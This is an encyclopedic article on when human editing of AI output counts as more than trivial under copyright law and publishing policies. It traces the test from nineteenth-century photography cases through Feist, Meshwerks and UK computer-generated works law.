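# How much human editing takes a work out of the rules for AI-generated content

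## The test and where it is used

Laws, publishers and online communities increasingly treat text, images and sound generated by artificial intelligence (AI) differently from human work. Many of their rules stop applying, or apply in a milder form, once a person has edited or reviewed the material enough. Under the general form of this test, a policy covers AI output that received no human editing or only trivial editing. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "trivial", which rule-makers use in at least five senses.

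A short version of the test comes from a mailing list for PostgreSQL, a free database program. In July 2024 contributors were arguing there about machine-written posts on the site that collects blogs about the program. In *Planet Postgres and the curse of AI*, Greg Sabino Mullane (2024) offered a definition worked out with ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM). Content counted as LLM-generated if a model had written most of it "without significant human alteration or editing". Mullane put text that a person had then substantially revised, corrected or enhanced in a separate class. Another contributor, Laurenz Albe, did not object to the definition but thought it useless as a policy, since nobody could prove that an author had not improved other parts of a bad post. Mullane agreed that certainty was impossible but still wanted a guideline that moderators could point to.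 PostgreSQL's blog policy, last updated in October 2025, contains no AI rule.

### Generative systems, copyright and de minimis

A generative AI system produces expressive material (text, images, audio or video) in response to a prompt, which is an instruction, usually in words, describing what the user wants. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) gives "cartoon spaceship" as an example of a short prompt. Many systems return different outputs for the same prompt, and an output can omit things the user asked for and include things the user never mentioned. People also use these systems for smaller tasks, such as correcting grammar or cleaning up a photograph, so it is hard to tell who did what from the use of AI alone.

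Copyright gives authors exclusive rights over their original expression, such as the wording of a story, but not over the ideas or facts in it. Skadden's *Copyright Office Provides Guidance on the Registration of Works* (2023), a law-firm briefing, cites the US Supreme Court's standard for originality from *Feist* v. *Rural* (1991), "independent creation plus a modicum of creativity". Very little creativity is needed, but the Court held in the same case that labour alone, or "sweat of the brow", is not enough. European law requires free and creative choices by the author.

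A derivative work is a new work based on an older one, such as a translation or a film of a novel, and its copyright covers only what the later author added. The U.S. Copyright Office applies the same rule by analogy to human-edited AI output, so a person who creatively rewrites an AI-written story owns the rewriting but not the AI's text. The edited story is not technically a derivative work under American law, because the older work must be a work of authorship and wholly AI-generated material is not one.

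*De minimis* is a legal term for something too small to take into account. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), a webinar transcript, gives the example of an artist who draws a car, a deer and a forest, then has AI sharpen the picture or turn the background from green to blue. The AI contribution is de minimis, but it would not be if AI had drawn the forest.

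### Why rule-makers want an editing test

One reason for the test is to keep the rules from covering the use of ordinary writing tools. A rule that applied to every document made with any help from AI would cover a novelist who ran a grammar check as well as a website that publishes a thousand articles a day without anyone reading them first. Similarly, the U.S. Copyright Office holds that using AI to assist human creativity, rather than replace it, does not affect copyright protection.

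Gwern, in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, a 2024 proposal for online forums, argued that writing a comment should never take its author much less effort than reading it takes everyone else. Since anyone can paste a question into a chatbot, a person who posts the answer owes readers some checking, selection or improvement. In September 2026, Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, law professors at Boston University, used a similar idea in a draft definition of "AI slop" as output that takes little exertion, shifts burdens onto its recipients and tends to degrade the field it enters. According to HaystackID's *Law Professors Propose a Three-Part Test for What Counts as AI Slop*, they deliberately left quality out of the definition, so a polished report can count as slop if nobody stands behind it, and a clumsy first draft may not.

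There is some evidence of such a burden, but it does not isolate the effect of AI. HaystackID describes curl, a widely used data-transfer tool whose maintainers paid rewards for reports of security flaws. The share of reports that turned out to be real fell from above 15 percent to below 5 percent in 2025, and the project ended the rewards in January 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, blamed AI but did not separate AI-generated reports from reports that were merely bad. The journal *Organization Science* received 42 percent more submissions in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022. Its editors suspect AI but allow for other causes, such as higher productivity.

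Rule-makers also want to reward human work. Some respondents to the U.S. Copyright Office's call for comments feared that a flood of AI output would weaken people's incentive to create, while others thought that protecting AI material would lead to more new works. Tying protection to what a person added keeps the reward for human work and still lets that person use AI.

These aims do not all call for the same test. If the aim is to prevent a flood of unread text, a careful fact-check should be enough, even if the checker changes nothing. A fact-check is irrelevant to copyright because checking facts adds no expression.

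### Five meanings of "trivial"

The most literal meaning is the amount of change. A standard measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, count it in words and divide by the length of the longer version, so that 0 means no change and 1 a completely different text. Even amount has parts, however. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, separate the scope of an edit, *Q*, which is the share of words it affects, from its intensity, *M*, the average size of the change to those words. The overall magnitude is their product:

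*S* = *Q* × *M*

An edit that touches 40 percent of the words at an intensity of 0.2 scores 0.08, and so does one that touches 10 percent at an intensity of 0.8. The first could be a light polish of the whole text and the second a rewritten conclusion, but a threshold on *S* would treat them alike. Both teams studied AI edits to human text, but the arithmetic is the same when a human edits AI-generated text.

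A second meaning concerns the kind of change. Correcting a thousand commas adds no creative expression, whereas writing a few new sentences may. Publishers have also long distinguished line editing, which reworks sentences, from copy-editing, which mostly corrects them. The science magazine Undark's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* rules out text that AI generated or line-edited but permits AI for light copy-editing.

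Edits can also be judged by how much they change the meaning. Adding "not" to a safety instruction changes one word but reverses the advice. Part of the European Union's AI Act uses this measure, since a provider need not mark output if its system has not substantially altered the user's input or its semantics. The moderators of LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI, warn that AI editing often adds qualifiers and swaps vocabulary in ways that alter what the author claimed, and that authors easily miss these changes.

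Some rules are based on the effort spent editing. An earlier LessWrong policy suggested at least one minute per 50 words. But effort is a poor measure of how much the text changed. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants edited scientific abstracts without knowing where they came from. They changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones, and rated the AI abstracts as more readable on average. A short list of changes is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, since the text may simply have seemed to need few.

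Finally, "trivial" can describe involvement in which nobody took responsibility. In July 2026 Moritz Angermann proposed a graded set of terms on a mailing list for the programming language Haskell. "Human-edited" text was machine output that a person had substantially modified. "Human-authored" work was whatever a person had understood, selected, revised, adopted and taken responsibility for, however its parts were produced. Tom (2026) objected on the list that nearly all the terms allowed an LLM to write large sections, and that the surest way to take responsibility for every word is to write it. Angermann's view allows a person to take responsibility for words after they are produced, while Tom's reply makes responsibility depend much more on composing them.

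The five senses can lead to opposite conclusions about the same edit. An editor might spend two hours checking an 800-word AI-written article on a medicine and change one figure, correcting a dose of 50 milligrams to 5. The edit is negligible in amount, and in kind it adds nothing that copyright protects, but it is substantial in effect on meaning, effort and responsibility. Someone else might run the article through a program that replaces every fifth word with a synonym, then post it unread. The amount of change is large, but there is little other human contribution.

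### Who edited whom

The examples so far mostly involve a person editing AI output, but in many disputes AI has changed something a person made. Measuring the human's changes is different from measuring the AI's, and rule-makers easily switch from one to the other.

The PostgreSQL debate moved from one test to another within five weeks. Mullane's July definition was about how much a person must alter AI text. By August, Momjian (2024), in *Planet Postgres and the curse of AI*, had agreed to Mullane's new proposal that authors use AI for "minor editing, not primary generation". A post that a model drafted and a person then thoroughly rewrote passes under the July wording but fails under the August one.

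In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the creator of a text, who supplies its content and logical order, from its editor, who controls the surface wording. That gives four classes: human text, AI text, human text polished by AI, and AI text edited by a person. They point out that academic policies often accept undisclosed AI polishing but often prohibit people from reworking AI text to get past a detector. That prohibition depends on the editor's motive. Someone who edits an AI draft to make it accurate is not trying to evade a detector, but knowing that a person edited AI text is not enough to tell why they did it.

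Some evidence suggests that edited texts keep traces of their original creator. Li and colleagues counted the rhetorical links between clauses, such as elaboration, contrast and cause, and compared their proportions using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. The average score was 0.92 between human texts and their AI-polished versions, 0.95 between AI texts and their human-edited versions, and 0.84 between human texts and AI-generated ones. These differences are small compared with the variation between documents, so the averages support the general idea better than they support a judgment on any single text. Shan and colleagues found differences in vocabulary across eight models and five kinds of writing. AI generation raised both lexical diversity and entropy, a measure of how evenly a text spreads its word use, while AI editing of human text raised diversity only slightly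 and lowered entropy. Lightly AI-edited prose evidently differs from AI-generated prose in kind as well as degree, so a single scale from "human" to "AI" will misplace some of it.

U.S. copyright practice applies the same originality test to human changes to AI output and to AI changes to human work. Copyright protects a person's changes to AI output if they are original in the *Feist* sense. When AI has changed a person's work, the U.S. Copyright Office tells applicants to ask whether the AI material would be copyrightable if a human had made it. If so, they must disclose that material and exclude it from their claim.

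### What depends on the answer

In the United States, a creator's ownership is at stake. By January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, with each registration covering only the human contribution. Publishers in the EU may have a duty to label. HaystackID notes that the AI Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or, for larger companies, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. The rules can also affect whether anyone will accept a writer's work. Microsoft's *MSN AI content policy* bars unreviewed AI content from the company's news portal under threat of suspension, while the EA Forum (2026), a site for the effective altruism movement, mostly allows such posts and labels them by how much of the wording a detector attributes to AI.

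These rules can lead to different outcomes for the same article. Suppose a model drafts a news report, and a journalist checks every claim, approves the wording unchanged and publishes it under an editor who takes responsibility for it. In the EU, the report may well need no label. MSN could carry it, but Undark would reject it. In the United States, the journalist would probably own no copyright in its sentences.

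Each of the following cases involves someone who drew a line of this kind, refused to draw one, or gave one up. Photographs come first because they required courts to separate human choices from a machine's work long before computers. Computer-assisted works then follow the same problem up to the arrival of generative AI. The US Copyright Office and the Chinese courts considered similar images but differed on how far prompting and adjusting count towards copyright. The labelling rules of the EU and India show legislators trying to write an editing exception into law. Such an exception is hard to draft, and AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?* reports that in March 2026 the EU's draft code of practice dropped its distinction between "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content. Amazon, the Authors Guild and the music industry set commercial terms without a legislature, while Wikipedia,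 LessWrong and MSN have to apply their rules to new submissions every day. Albe's objection about proof applies to all of these cases and is discussed after them.

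## Photographs and the legal origin of the trivial-change test

By the 1880s American courts already had to ask how much of a picture came from a person and how much from a machine. In January 1882 Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, made a portrait of the writer Oscar Wilde. A printing firm, Burrow-Giles, sold 85,000 copies without permission. When Sarony sued, the firm argued that Congress had no power to protect photographs, because the Constitution lets Congress protect only the "writings" of "authors". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument and gave its reasons in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony*, decided in March 1884.

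The firm accepted that a painting or an engraving embodies its maker's ideas, but argued that a photograph was a "mere mechanical reproduction" of whatever stood in front of the lens. The inventors of the chemicals and the apparatus might deserve patents, it said, but taking a picture with them left no room for originality, and the best photograph was the most accurate one.

The Court defined an author as the person to whom something "owes its origin". It reasoned that "writings" could not mean only words, because the first Congress had protected maps and charts alongside books in 1790. It then considered the trial court's findings that Sarony had posed Wilde, selected and arranged the costume, draperies and accessories, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. All of this came from Sarony and showed in the print, and it did not matter that a camera had recorded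 it.

The Court conceded that the firm's objection might be right about "the ordinary production of a photograph" and said that on this question "we decide nothing". It also required the photographer, like anyone else who sued over a copyright, to prove in court that the work was original, because officials did not examine copyright claims in advance as they did patent applications. At the time, an author could secure a copyright by depositing two copies of the work and its title page.

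The justices found support in an English case of 1883, *Nottage v. Jackson*. The owners of a London studio had arranged to photograph the Australian cricket team and sent an employee to do it. They registered themselves as the authors and lost, because the English judges considered the author to be the person who had placed the players and formed the picture, not whoever had commissioned it.

### From "merely trivial" to "substantial"

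Sarony started with a live sitter, but the word "trivial" came into the law through people who started with an existing work. *Alfred Bell & Co. Ltd. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc* (Frank, 1951), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York, dealt with mezzotints, engravings that render a painting in tones of light and dark. The paintings were in the public domain, so anyone could copy them, but the defendants had copied the mezzotints. They argued that copyright, like a patent, required a high degree of inventiveness.

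Frank answered that the Constitution treats authors and inventors separately. An author only has to contribute "something more than a 'merely trivial' variation, something recognizably 'his own.'" The addition could be poor art, and two people who worked independently could even own separate copyrights in identical works. The mezzotints met this test easily, since an engraver has to decide which lines and dots will represent the painter's shading.

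There was evidence that the engravers had not tried to imitate the paintings exactly, but Frank added that the copyrights would have been valid even if the differences had been accidental. A copyist with bad eyesight, or one startled by thunder, might produce a distinguishable variation and could then adopt it. Frank recalled Plutarch's story of a painter who could not paint the foam at a horse's mouth, threw a sponge at the picture in anger and got the effect he wanted. Taken literally, this means a person can become the author of something by recognising its merit once it exists. But the remark was an aside, and in each example the accident happened to someone who was already making the picture. Its scope is now disputed, since the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) denies that Jason Allen, who likens an image generator to a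 camera, can adopt expression he did not author.

Twenty-five years after *Alfred Bell*, the same court made the test sound much stricter. In *L. Batlin & Son, Inc. v. Jeffrey Snyder*, Oakes (1976) wrote for six of nine judges about a toy savings bank in which a figure of Uncle Sam drops a coin into a carpetbag. The design dated back to at least 1886 and had long been in the public domain. Jeffrey Snyder had a Hong Kong firm remake it in plastic. His version was two inches shorter, with the umbrella moulded into the figure, and the eagle on the base held leaves instead of arrows, which did not reproduce well at that size. Snyder registered a copyright. The US customs service then told a competitor, Batlin, that the copyright covered the plastic banks it was importing, and also refused entry to its cast-iron ones.

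Frank had taken the words "merely trivial" from a 1945 decision, *Chamberlin v. Uris Sales*, which required "some substantial, not merely trivial originality", but he left out "substantial". Oakes restored it. He required a copy to have "at least some substantial variation", and the sort of change that might occur in any translation to a new medium was not enough. The two versions of the test differ only for changes that are more than trivial but less than substantial, and Snyder's was arguably one of these.

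Oakes worried about others who wanted to use the old design. He wrote that protecting "minuscule variations" would put "a weapon for harassment" into the hands of people who meant to monopolise public property. Judge Meskill, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that Snyder's copyright would stop others only from copying Snyder's own version. That is right in principle, but it is hard to reconcile with what had happened to the cast-iron banks at the border, because a customs officer cannot easily tell which of two nearly identical versions a competitor copied.

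Meskill's argument about motive was stronger. Oakes had held it against Snyder that the changes served only to make the bank easier and probably cheaper to manufacture. Meskill thought an author's reasons should be irrelevant, since under *Alfred Bell* even an accidental change, such as a slip caused by a clap of thunder, could count as original. It is hard to see why a deliberate change made to reduce moulding costs should not count too.

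Oakes, writing for the majority, also suggested that sheer artistic skill and effort might at some point replace substantial variation, but Snyder had not reached that point. The plastic model had taken about two days' work. Oakes contrasted it with *Alva Studios v. Winninger*, a 1959 case in which a court protected an exact scale reduction of Rodin's sculpture *Hand of God* because making it took a highly skilled sculptor many hours.

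### Why effort stopped counting

The Supreme Court removed most of that room in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc* (O'Connor, 1991), a case about telephone directories. The publisher Feist wanted to combine the listings of 11 Kansas telephone companies into one directory. Rural, the only company that refused a licence, found 1,309 of its own listings among Feist's 46,878, including four fictitious entries it had planted to detect copying. Feist had clearly copied the listings, but it won because nothing it had taken was original to Rural.

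Some American courts had protected directories for decades as a reward for "industrious collection". A 1922 decision held that a man who walks through a town recording residents' names, occupations and street numbers is the author of that material. O'Connor replied that such a person discovers facts and does not create them, just as a census taker does not create the population. Protecting the labour would also oblige the next compiler to walk the same streets. A compiler can own only an original selection or arrangement, and even then the copyright is "thin", because rivals may take the facts and arrange them differently.

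O'Connor expected the vast majority of works to meet the low standard for creativity, but Rural's white pages did not. They listed every subscriber's most basic details in alphabetical order, an arrangement she called "practically inevitable". Copyright excludes a work only if its creative spark is missing or "so trivial as to be virtually nonexistent", and it protects only the parts of a work that have "more than a de minimis quantum of creativity".

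This changed the meaning of "trivial." Oakes had asked how much two objects differed, while O'Connor asked how much creativity the claimant had contributed. Long, laborious work can involve no creativity, so from then on the amount of change mattered only as evidence of a creative choice.

### Two copies that were too faithful

The Bridgeman Art Library held colour transparencies of public-domain paintings and sued the software company Corel for copying them. Kaplan first dismissed the claim under British law. The protests that followed included a letter from William Patry, who had written a copyright treatise, arguing that an American court had to apply American law to decide whether the pictures had copyright. In *The Bridgeman Art Library, Ltd. v. Corel Corporation*, Kaplan (1999) reconsidered, agreed that American law governed, and dismissed the claim again.

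He accepted that most photographs are original, and cited a British treatise for three ways they can be. A photographer may choose the angle, light, exposure, filters or developing method, may create the scene or pose the group, or may be in the right place at the right time, such as when an elephant fights a tiger. Bridgeman's transparencies were original in none of these ways, because its photographers were trying to reproduce the paintings without adding anything of their own. They used colour bars to match the paintings' colours, and Bridgeman's own lawyers said that it tried to make each transparency look as identical to the original as possible.

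Bridgeman argued that its photographs took more skill than photocopies. Kaplan assumed that they took skill and effort but held that neither mattered when the aim was "absolute fidelity". The Copyright Office had registered one of the transparencies, of *The Laughing Cavalier*, but this did not help Bridgeman. Kaplan reasoned that most photographs qualify for copyright, so a registration certificate does not show whether a particular photograph does. He was a trial judge, so his ruling did not bind other courts, but a federal appeals court relied on his reasoning nine years later.

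That appeal concerned the advertising for Toyota's 2004 cars. *Meshwerks, Inc. v. Toyota Motor Sales U.S.A., Inc* (Gorsuch, 2008) describes how Meshwerks, a digital modelling company, covered each vehicle with a grid of tape and ran a measuring arm over it. Software joined the measured points into a wire frame. The frame was still far from convincing, so Meshwerks's staff reshaped it by hand. They built the wheels, headlights and door handles from photographs because the arm could not measure them accurately. The company said about 90 percent of the points came from this handwork. Each vehicle took nearly 80 to 100 hours. Other companies then added colour, texture, lighting and movement. Meshwerks sued when its models appeared in more advertisements than it said it had agreed to.

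Meshwerks lost without a trial. Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, treated the models as substitutes for product photographs and looked for the choices that make a photograph original. Meshwerks had chosen no lighting, shading, background or angle. That left "the car as car", which Toyota's designers had originated. He did not play down the labour, but said that a court looks "only at the final product, not the process", so even creative work along the way does not guarantee a copyright. He also doubted that the *Hand of God* decision, which Oakes had carefully distinguished, was still good law after *Feist*.

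Gorsuch also relied on Meshwerks's intentions, which is hard to reconcile with judging only the product. He explained that someone who sets out to copy is more likely to produce a copy. An accidental artist could still get a copyright, so his reasoning left *Alfred Bell*'s thunderclap example intact. With so many points placed by hand, the models must have departed from the real cars somewhere. Meshwerks might have claimed those departures as distinguishable variations, but that would have been a difficult argument for a company that sells accurate models.

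Patry, whose treatise Gorsuch cited several times, doubted the result. In *not model decision*, a blog post on the trial court's ruling, Patry (2006) argued that architectural drawings also have to be accurate and are still protected for the skill and judgment in them. The trial judge had accepted that Meshwerks made many skilled judgments, and Patry thought that should have been enough. After the appeal, Patry (2008) still had doubts, though he thought the question was closer than he had before. In a passage that Schwimmer Legal (2008) quotes, he gives the example of superrealist oil paintings, which a viewer can mistake for photographs but nobody would call unoriginal. The same passage largely answers his objection, because a superrealist painter still chooses the light and the angle, and at Toyota other contractors had made those choices. His example does show that realism alone cannot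 explain why Meshwerks lost, which was because its models were realistic and contained nothing else.

### The European standard and Germany's second right

The leading European case concerns portraits of an Austrian girl taken by Eva-Maria Painer, a freelance photographer who worked in nurseries and day homes, before the girl was abducted in 1998 at age ten. After the girl escaped in 2006, newspapers printed the portraits without Painer's consent. Several also printed a computer-made image, based on the portraits, of how she might look by then. The publishers argued that a portrait leaves so little creative freedom that its protection must be narrow, if it has any.

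In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Painer v Standard* (2011) the judges disagreed. A photograph qualifies if it is its author's own intellectual creation, reflecting the author's personality through free and creative choices. They found room for such choices at three stages:

- Before the shot, a portrait photographer can choose the background, the pose and the lighting.
- While taking it, the photographer can choose the framing, the angle of view and the atmosphere.
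- Afterwards, the photographer can choose among developing techniques or use computer software.

The national court had to decide whether Painer had made such choices. If she had, her portrait was entitled to as much protection as any other work.

Sarony's choices would satisfy this test as easily as they satisfied the American one. The courts seem further apart on how much protection a photograph then gets. Gorsuch described two rulings on photographs of a vodka bottle, in which the photographer had a copyright but could not stop a rival from photographing the same bottle with different light, shadow and angle. He called that copyright "thin", perhaps enforceable only against exact duplication. The European judges refused to make the extent of protection depend on how much creative freedom a type of work allows. The practical difference may be small, since neither system gives a photographer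 rights in the bottle itself.

The Court of Justice refined the standard in December 2025 in *Mio* and *konektra*, two joined disputes about furniture. A choice dictated by technical constraints is not creative, and a free choice counts only if it leaves the mark of the author's personality on the object. It is therefore risky to treat each setting available to a photographer as a creative decision.

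EU law also lets member states protect "other photographs", meaning those that are not original, and Germany does. Section 72 of its Copyright Act gives the maker of a simple photograph, such as a holiday snapshot, much the same rights as the author of a photographic work, but generally for 50 years after publication instead of the author's lifetime plus 70. German courts require a small amount of personal effort, which excludes a photocopy, but no creative choices. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this right to a museum's photographs of paintings, the kind of picture for which Kaplan had refused protection. Under a 2019 EU directive, however, a faithful reproduction of a work of visual art gets no new right of any kind once the copyright in that work has expired. Germany wrote this rule into its own law in 2021. The right in simple photographs otherwise survives, and it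 rewards effort without originality, which is roughly what O'Connor said American copyright could not do.

### How far the camera analogy goes

Everything the Supreme Court credited to Sarony happened before the exposure. He arranged a scene, the camera recorded it, and anyone could see the arrangement in the print. The analogy is strongest for a machine that carries a person's choices through to the result. It is weaker where the photographer arranges nothing. A person who photographs the elephant and the tiger chooses a position and a moment, which is enough according to the treatise Kaplan quoted, but most of what makes the picture interesting comes from the animals.

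The analogy with photographs does not favour everyone who uses a machine. In 1921 the trial judge Learned Hand remarked that no photograph, however simple, could escape "the personal influence of the author". Gorsuch rejected the inference some readers drew from this, that every photograph has a copyright. He held that digital models, like photographs, may or may not be original. The U.S. Copyright Office cites his opinion as an example of courts applying ordinary standards of originality to new technology. Using a camera neither establishes nor rules out originality, so a court still has to find the author's choices in the work.

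A photographer who poses and lights a sitter owns the copyright in the portrait, whether or not any retouching follows. Editing becomes decisive when the underlying picture is not the editor's own. Suppose someone spends forty hours removing scratches from a faded 1890 portrait, long out of copyright, and matching its tones to a surviving print. On Gorsuch's reasoning, the restorer gets no copyright, because even a perfect restoration only copies the original. Someone who instead spent twenty minutes painting an imaginary garden behind the sitter would probably own the copyright in the garden.

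A court first removes whatever the claimant did not originate, then applies the *Feist* test to what remains. With a new photograph, the pose, light, angle and moment may all remain, so the low bar is easy to clear. With an altered copy, only the changes remain, and many of them are there to make the copy accurate, cheaper or easier to read. This subtraction mostly explains why the law seems to set a higher standard for altered copies than for new pictures. Meshwerks complained of such a double standard, and Gorsuch denied it in a footnote. Oakes's demand for "substantial" variation does add some strictness, which is hard to reconcile with O'Connor's statement that "even a slight amount" of creativity will do. The subtraction also explains why a person who edits AI output is in a position closer to the restorer's than to Sarony's, as long as nobody counts as the author of the output itself.

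## Computer-assisted works before generative AI

In the 1960s, the U.S. Copyright Office first had to decide who was the author of a computer's output. It had already received an application to register a musical composition created by computer, and in the 1965 fiscal year applicants also claimed copyright in an abstract drawing and various compilations. The *Annual Report of the Examining Division, Copyright Office* (1965) explained that the Office could not refuse a work merely because someone had used a computer to make it, since a typed manuscript can be copyrighted even though a typewriter is a machine. The Office had to decide whether a human was the author, with the computer "merely being the instrument", or whether a machine had conceived and executed the work.

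Abraham Kaminstein, who headed the U.S. Copyright Office as Register of Copyrights, put the question in nearly the same words but listed the elements of authorship to look for: literary, artistic or musical expression, and selection and arrangement. The Office still quotes his version in its 2025 report on AI. It works best when a work is clearly human or clearly machine-made. Kaminstein expected a work to be "basically" human or not, so it is unclear how to treat a machine's tune that a person has arranged for strings. His version also doesn't cover a drawing that a person conceived and a machine executed.

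Ringer's division also expected many applicants to hide how the work was made, so that the Office would register things it would have refused if it had known. Albe made much the same objection about blog posts 59 years later.

### CONTU and the "inert instrument"

In 1974 Congress gave the question to the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), whose *Final Report* (1978) found no special problem. The report described the computer as "an inert instrument" like a camera or a typewriter, which did only what people directed it to do. The commission cited a letter from John McCarthy, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, for the view that machines able to create independently were too speculative to consider yet.

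CONTU therefore applied ordinary copyright law. It quoted the "merely trivial" passage from *Alfred Bell* and required "at least minimal human creative effort at the time the work is produced". The author was whoever used the computer. Someone who only wrote the program or supplied the data was not an author of the result, just as a novelist is not the author of a translation of the novel. The user still needed permission to use a protected program or database, and without it might lose some or all of the copyright in the result.

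This answer is hard to apply to one of the commission's own examples, a program designed to select notes and arrange them into a composition. Someone who merely starts such a program employs the computer but contributes almost nothing when the music is produced, and the programmer's creative effort came earlier. On CONTU's test, the piece may have no author. The Copyright Office had a stricter practice, which CONTU mentioned in a footnote as though it were the same approach. Examiners asked how an applicant had made a computer composition and registered it only if the applicant had exercised "sufficient control" over its production. Control is a much better test than use, but neither the Office nor CONTU said how much control was sufficient.

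### The "lion's share" cases

In later American cases, it was the owners of the program who claimed the output. *Torah Soft Ltd. v. Drosnin* (2001), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, concerned *The Bible Code*, a bestseller by the journalist Michael Drosnin about predictions supposedly hidden in the Hebrew Bible. Believers find them by reading letters at equal intervals. The name Yitzhak Rabin, for example, appears once, with 4,772 letters between each letter of the name and the next. Torah Soft sold a program that searched for such sequences and displayed them in a grid, and Drosnin printed about 100 of the grids without its consent.

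Drosnin's side argued that he was the author of the grids because he had typed in the search terms. Judge Scheindlin disagreed, because the same term always produced the same grid and a word or short phrase was too little to be original. She said that users of computer art programs often supply "the lion's share of the creativity", whereas here the program did most of the work and the user's role was "marginal".

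Torah Soft still lost, because the Bible is in the public domain and the company had not invented the grid, which was one of very few ways to show the results. Its owner had replaced letters in the names of God with symbols to follow a religious rule, but Scheindlin found these changes functional and the choice of symbols trivial. Neither the person who typed the search nor the company that wrote the program had any copyright in the grids.

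The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a more complicated program in *Design Data Corp. v. Unigate Enterprise* (2017). The program, SDS/2, applies building and engineering codes to a user's data to produce drawings and models of steel components. Unigate sold drawings that a Chinese contractor had made with an unauthorised copy of SDS/2. Design Data argued that its copyright in the program also covered the drawings. The judges assumed, without deciding, that it could if the program did most of the work and the user's input was marginal. Design Data lost that claim because it had offered no evidence of either.

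A ruling that a program's owner has no claim to a drawing does not establish that the user is its author, and the judges in *Design Data* had no reason to ask whether the contractor had made any creative choices. A "lion's share" test also compares the user's contribution with the program's, whereas *Feist* sets a minimum for each contribution, so a user whose part is small next to the program's could still have added enough to own that part.

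### Copyright without a human author in the UK

British law took another route in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which defines a computer-generated work as one with no human author. Under section 9, the author of a work is normally the person who creates it, but for computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, section 9(3) makes the author whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". Authors Alliance's *The UK's Curious Case of Copyright for AI-Generated Works* (2025) describes this as authorship by legal fiction. Copyright in these works lasts 50 years from creation, whereas ordinary copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.

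The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the original reasons for the law. Lord Young, the minister responsible, told Parliament that it was the first copyright law in the world to deal specifically with AI and would let people invest in AI systems with confidence. The government also had in mind weather maps, statistical data and expert-system output, which were valuable but not clearly protected.

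Elsewhere in copyright law, a work is protected only if a person contributed something to it, but section 9(3) applies only if nobody contributed enough to be an author. Suppose a company's software writes a market report and an employee corrects two commas. The report presumably remains computer-generated, and the company can claim 50 years of protection. If the employee creatively rewrites half of it, the rewritten half should get ordinary copyright. The report is protected in both cases, but the amount of editing determines which kind of protection applies.

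The main English case is the High Court's *Nova Productions Ltd v Mazooma Games Ltd & Ors* (2006). Nova made a coin-operated pool game called Pocket Money and accused the makers of two rival games of copying it. The game's designer, David Jones, had produced the graphics in Photoshop and written the program. During play, the program combined the stored images into frames whose appearance depended partly on how the player aimed the cue and timed the shot.

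Mr Justice Kitchin held that Jones was the author of the frames and the player was not, because the player had contributed no artistic skill and had only played the game. According to *Computer software copyright*, an account of the litigation by the law firm CMS, each frame was a computer-generated work and Jones had made the necessary arrangements. Kitchin was slightly more cautious and applied section 9(3) only in so far as the frames were computer-generated. Nova still lost, because its rivals had taken only general ideas.

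*Nova* is therefore a weak guide to output that involves little human creativity, because Jones had drawn the table and balls that appeared in the frames. It is also unclear who would be the author under the section when someone uses another company's AI system. The UK government thinks it will usually be the person who typed the prompt. But Jones had devised the rules the program used to make each frame, so his role was closer to that of an AI system's developer than its user. The government's reading is probably still the better one, since a prompter is trying to get a picture, unlike a pool player trying to win a game, but English courts have not yet decided the question.

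The section covers only original works, and British courts now apply the same standard of originality as *Painer*. It is hard to see how a work without a human author could meet that standard. Goold (2021) had already asked in *The Curious Case of Computer-Generated Works* how the section could be reconciled with the originality requirement. The government thinks a court is unlikely to rule that the section can never apply, because Parliament plainly meant it to have some effect. But it concedes that, without case law, nobody knows what an original but wholly machine-made work would be.

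In December 2024 the government opened a consultation on the protection, which it preferred to abolish unless someone showed that it did some good. Fewer than half of the 11,520 respondents answered the questions about it, and 78 percent of those who answered them in the online survey opposed keeping it. That figure should be read with care because many responses to the consultation followed templates circulated by interested organisations. The lack of people defending the right is better evidence against it. Few AI companies said much about it, and OpenAI said that abolition would not affect it because it claims no copyright in its systems' output. However, 41 percent of those who answered a question about their own organisation expected abolition to do some harm, and the most common written worry was confusion.

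In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the protection unless evidence emerged of its continuing value, and to monitor its use in the meantime. Works that people make with AI assistance would keep their copyright. So would AI-generated sound recordings and films, because British law protects the producer's investment in a recording, whatever it contains. Abolition would mainly affect text and images, where an editor's contribution would then determine whether copyright existed.

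Parliament has not yet made the change. Section 9(3) was still in the Act in June 2026, with no amendments pending. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, complained in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter to a minister, that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it would take. She also asked which minister was now responsible for the subject, but none of her questions mentioned computer-generated works.

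### Output that nobody wrote in Australia

Australia has no equivalent of section 9(3), and two 2010 rulings against the telephone company Telstra show how this affects automated work. In 2002 the Federal Court had protected Telstra's directories for the labour of compiling them, but in 2009 the High Court put the emphasis back on authors in a dispute over television schedules. Telstra then lost *Telstra v. Phone Directories*, its suit against a rival publisher, at trial and on appeal.

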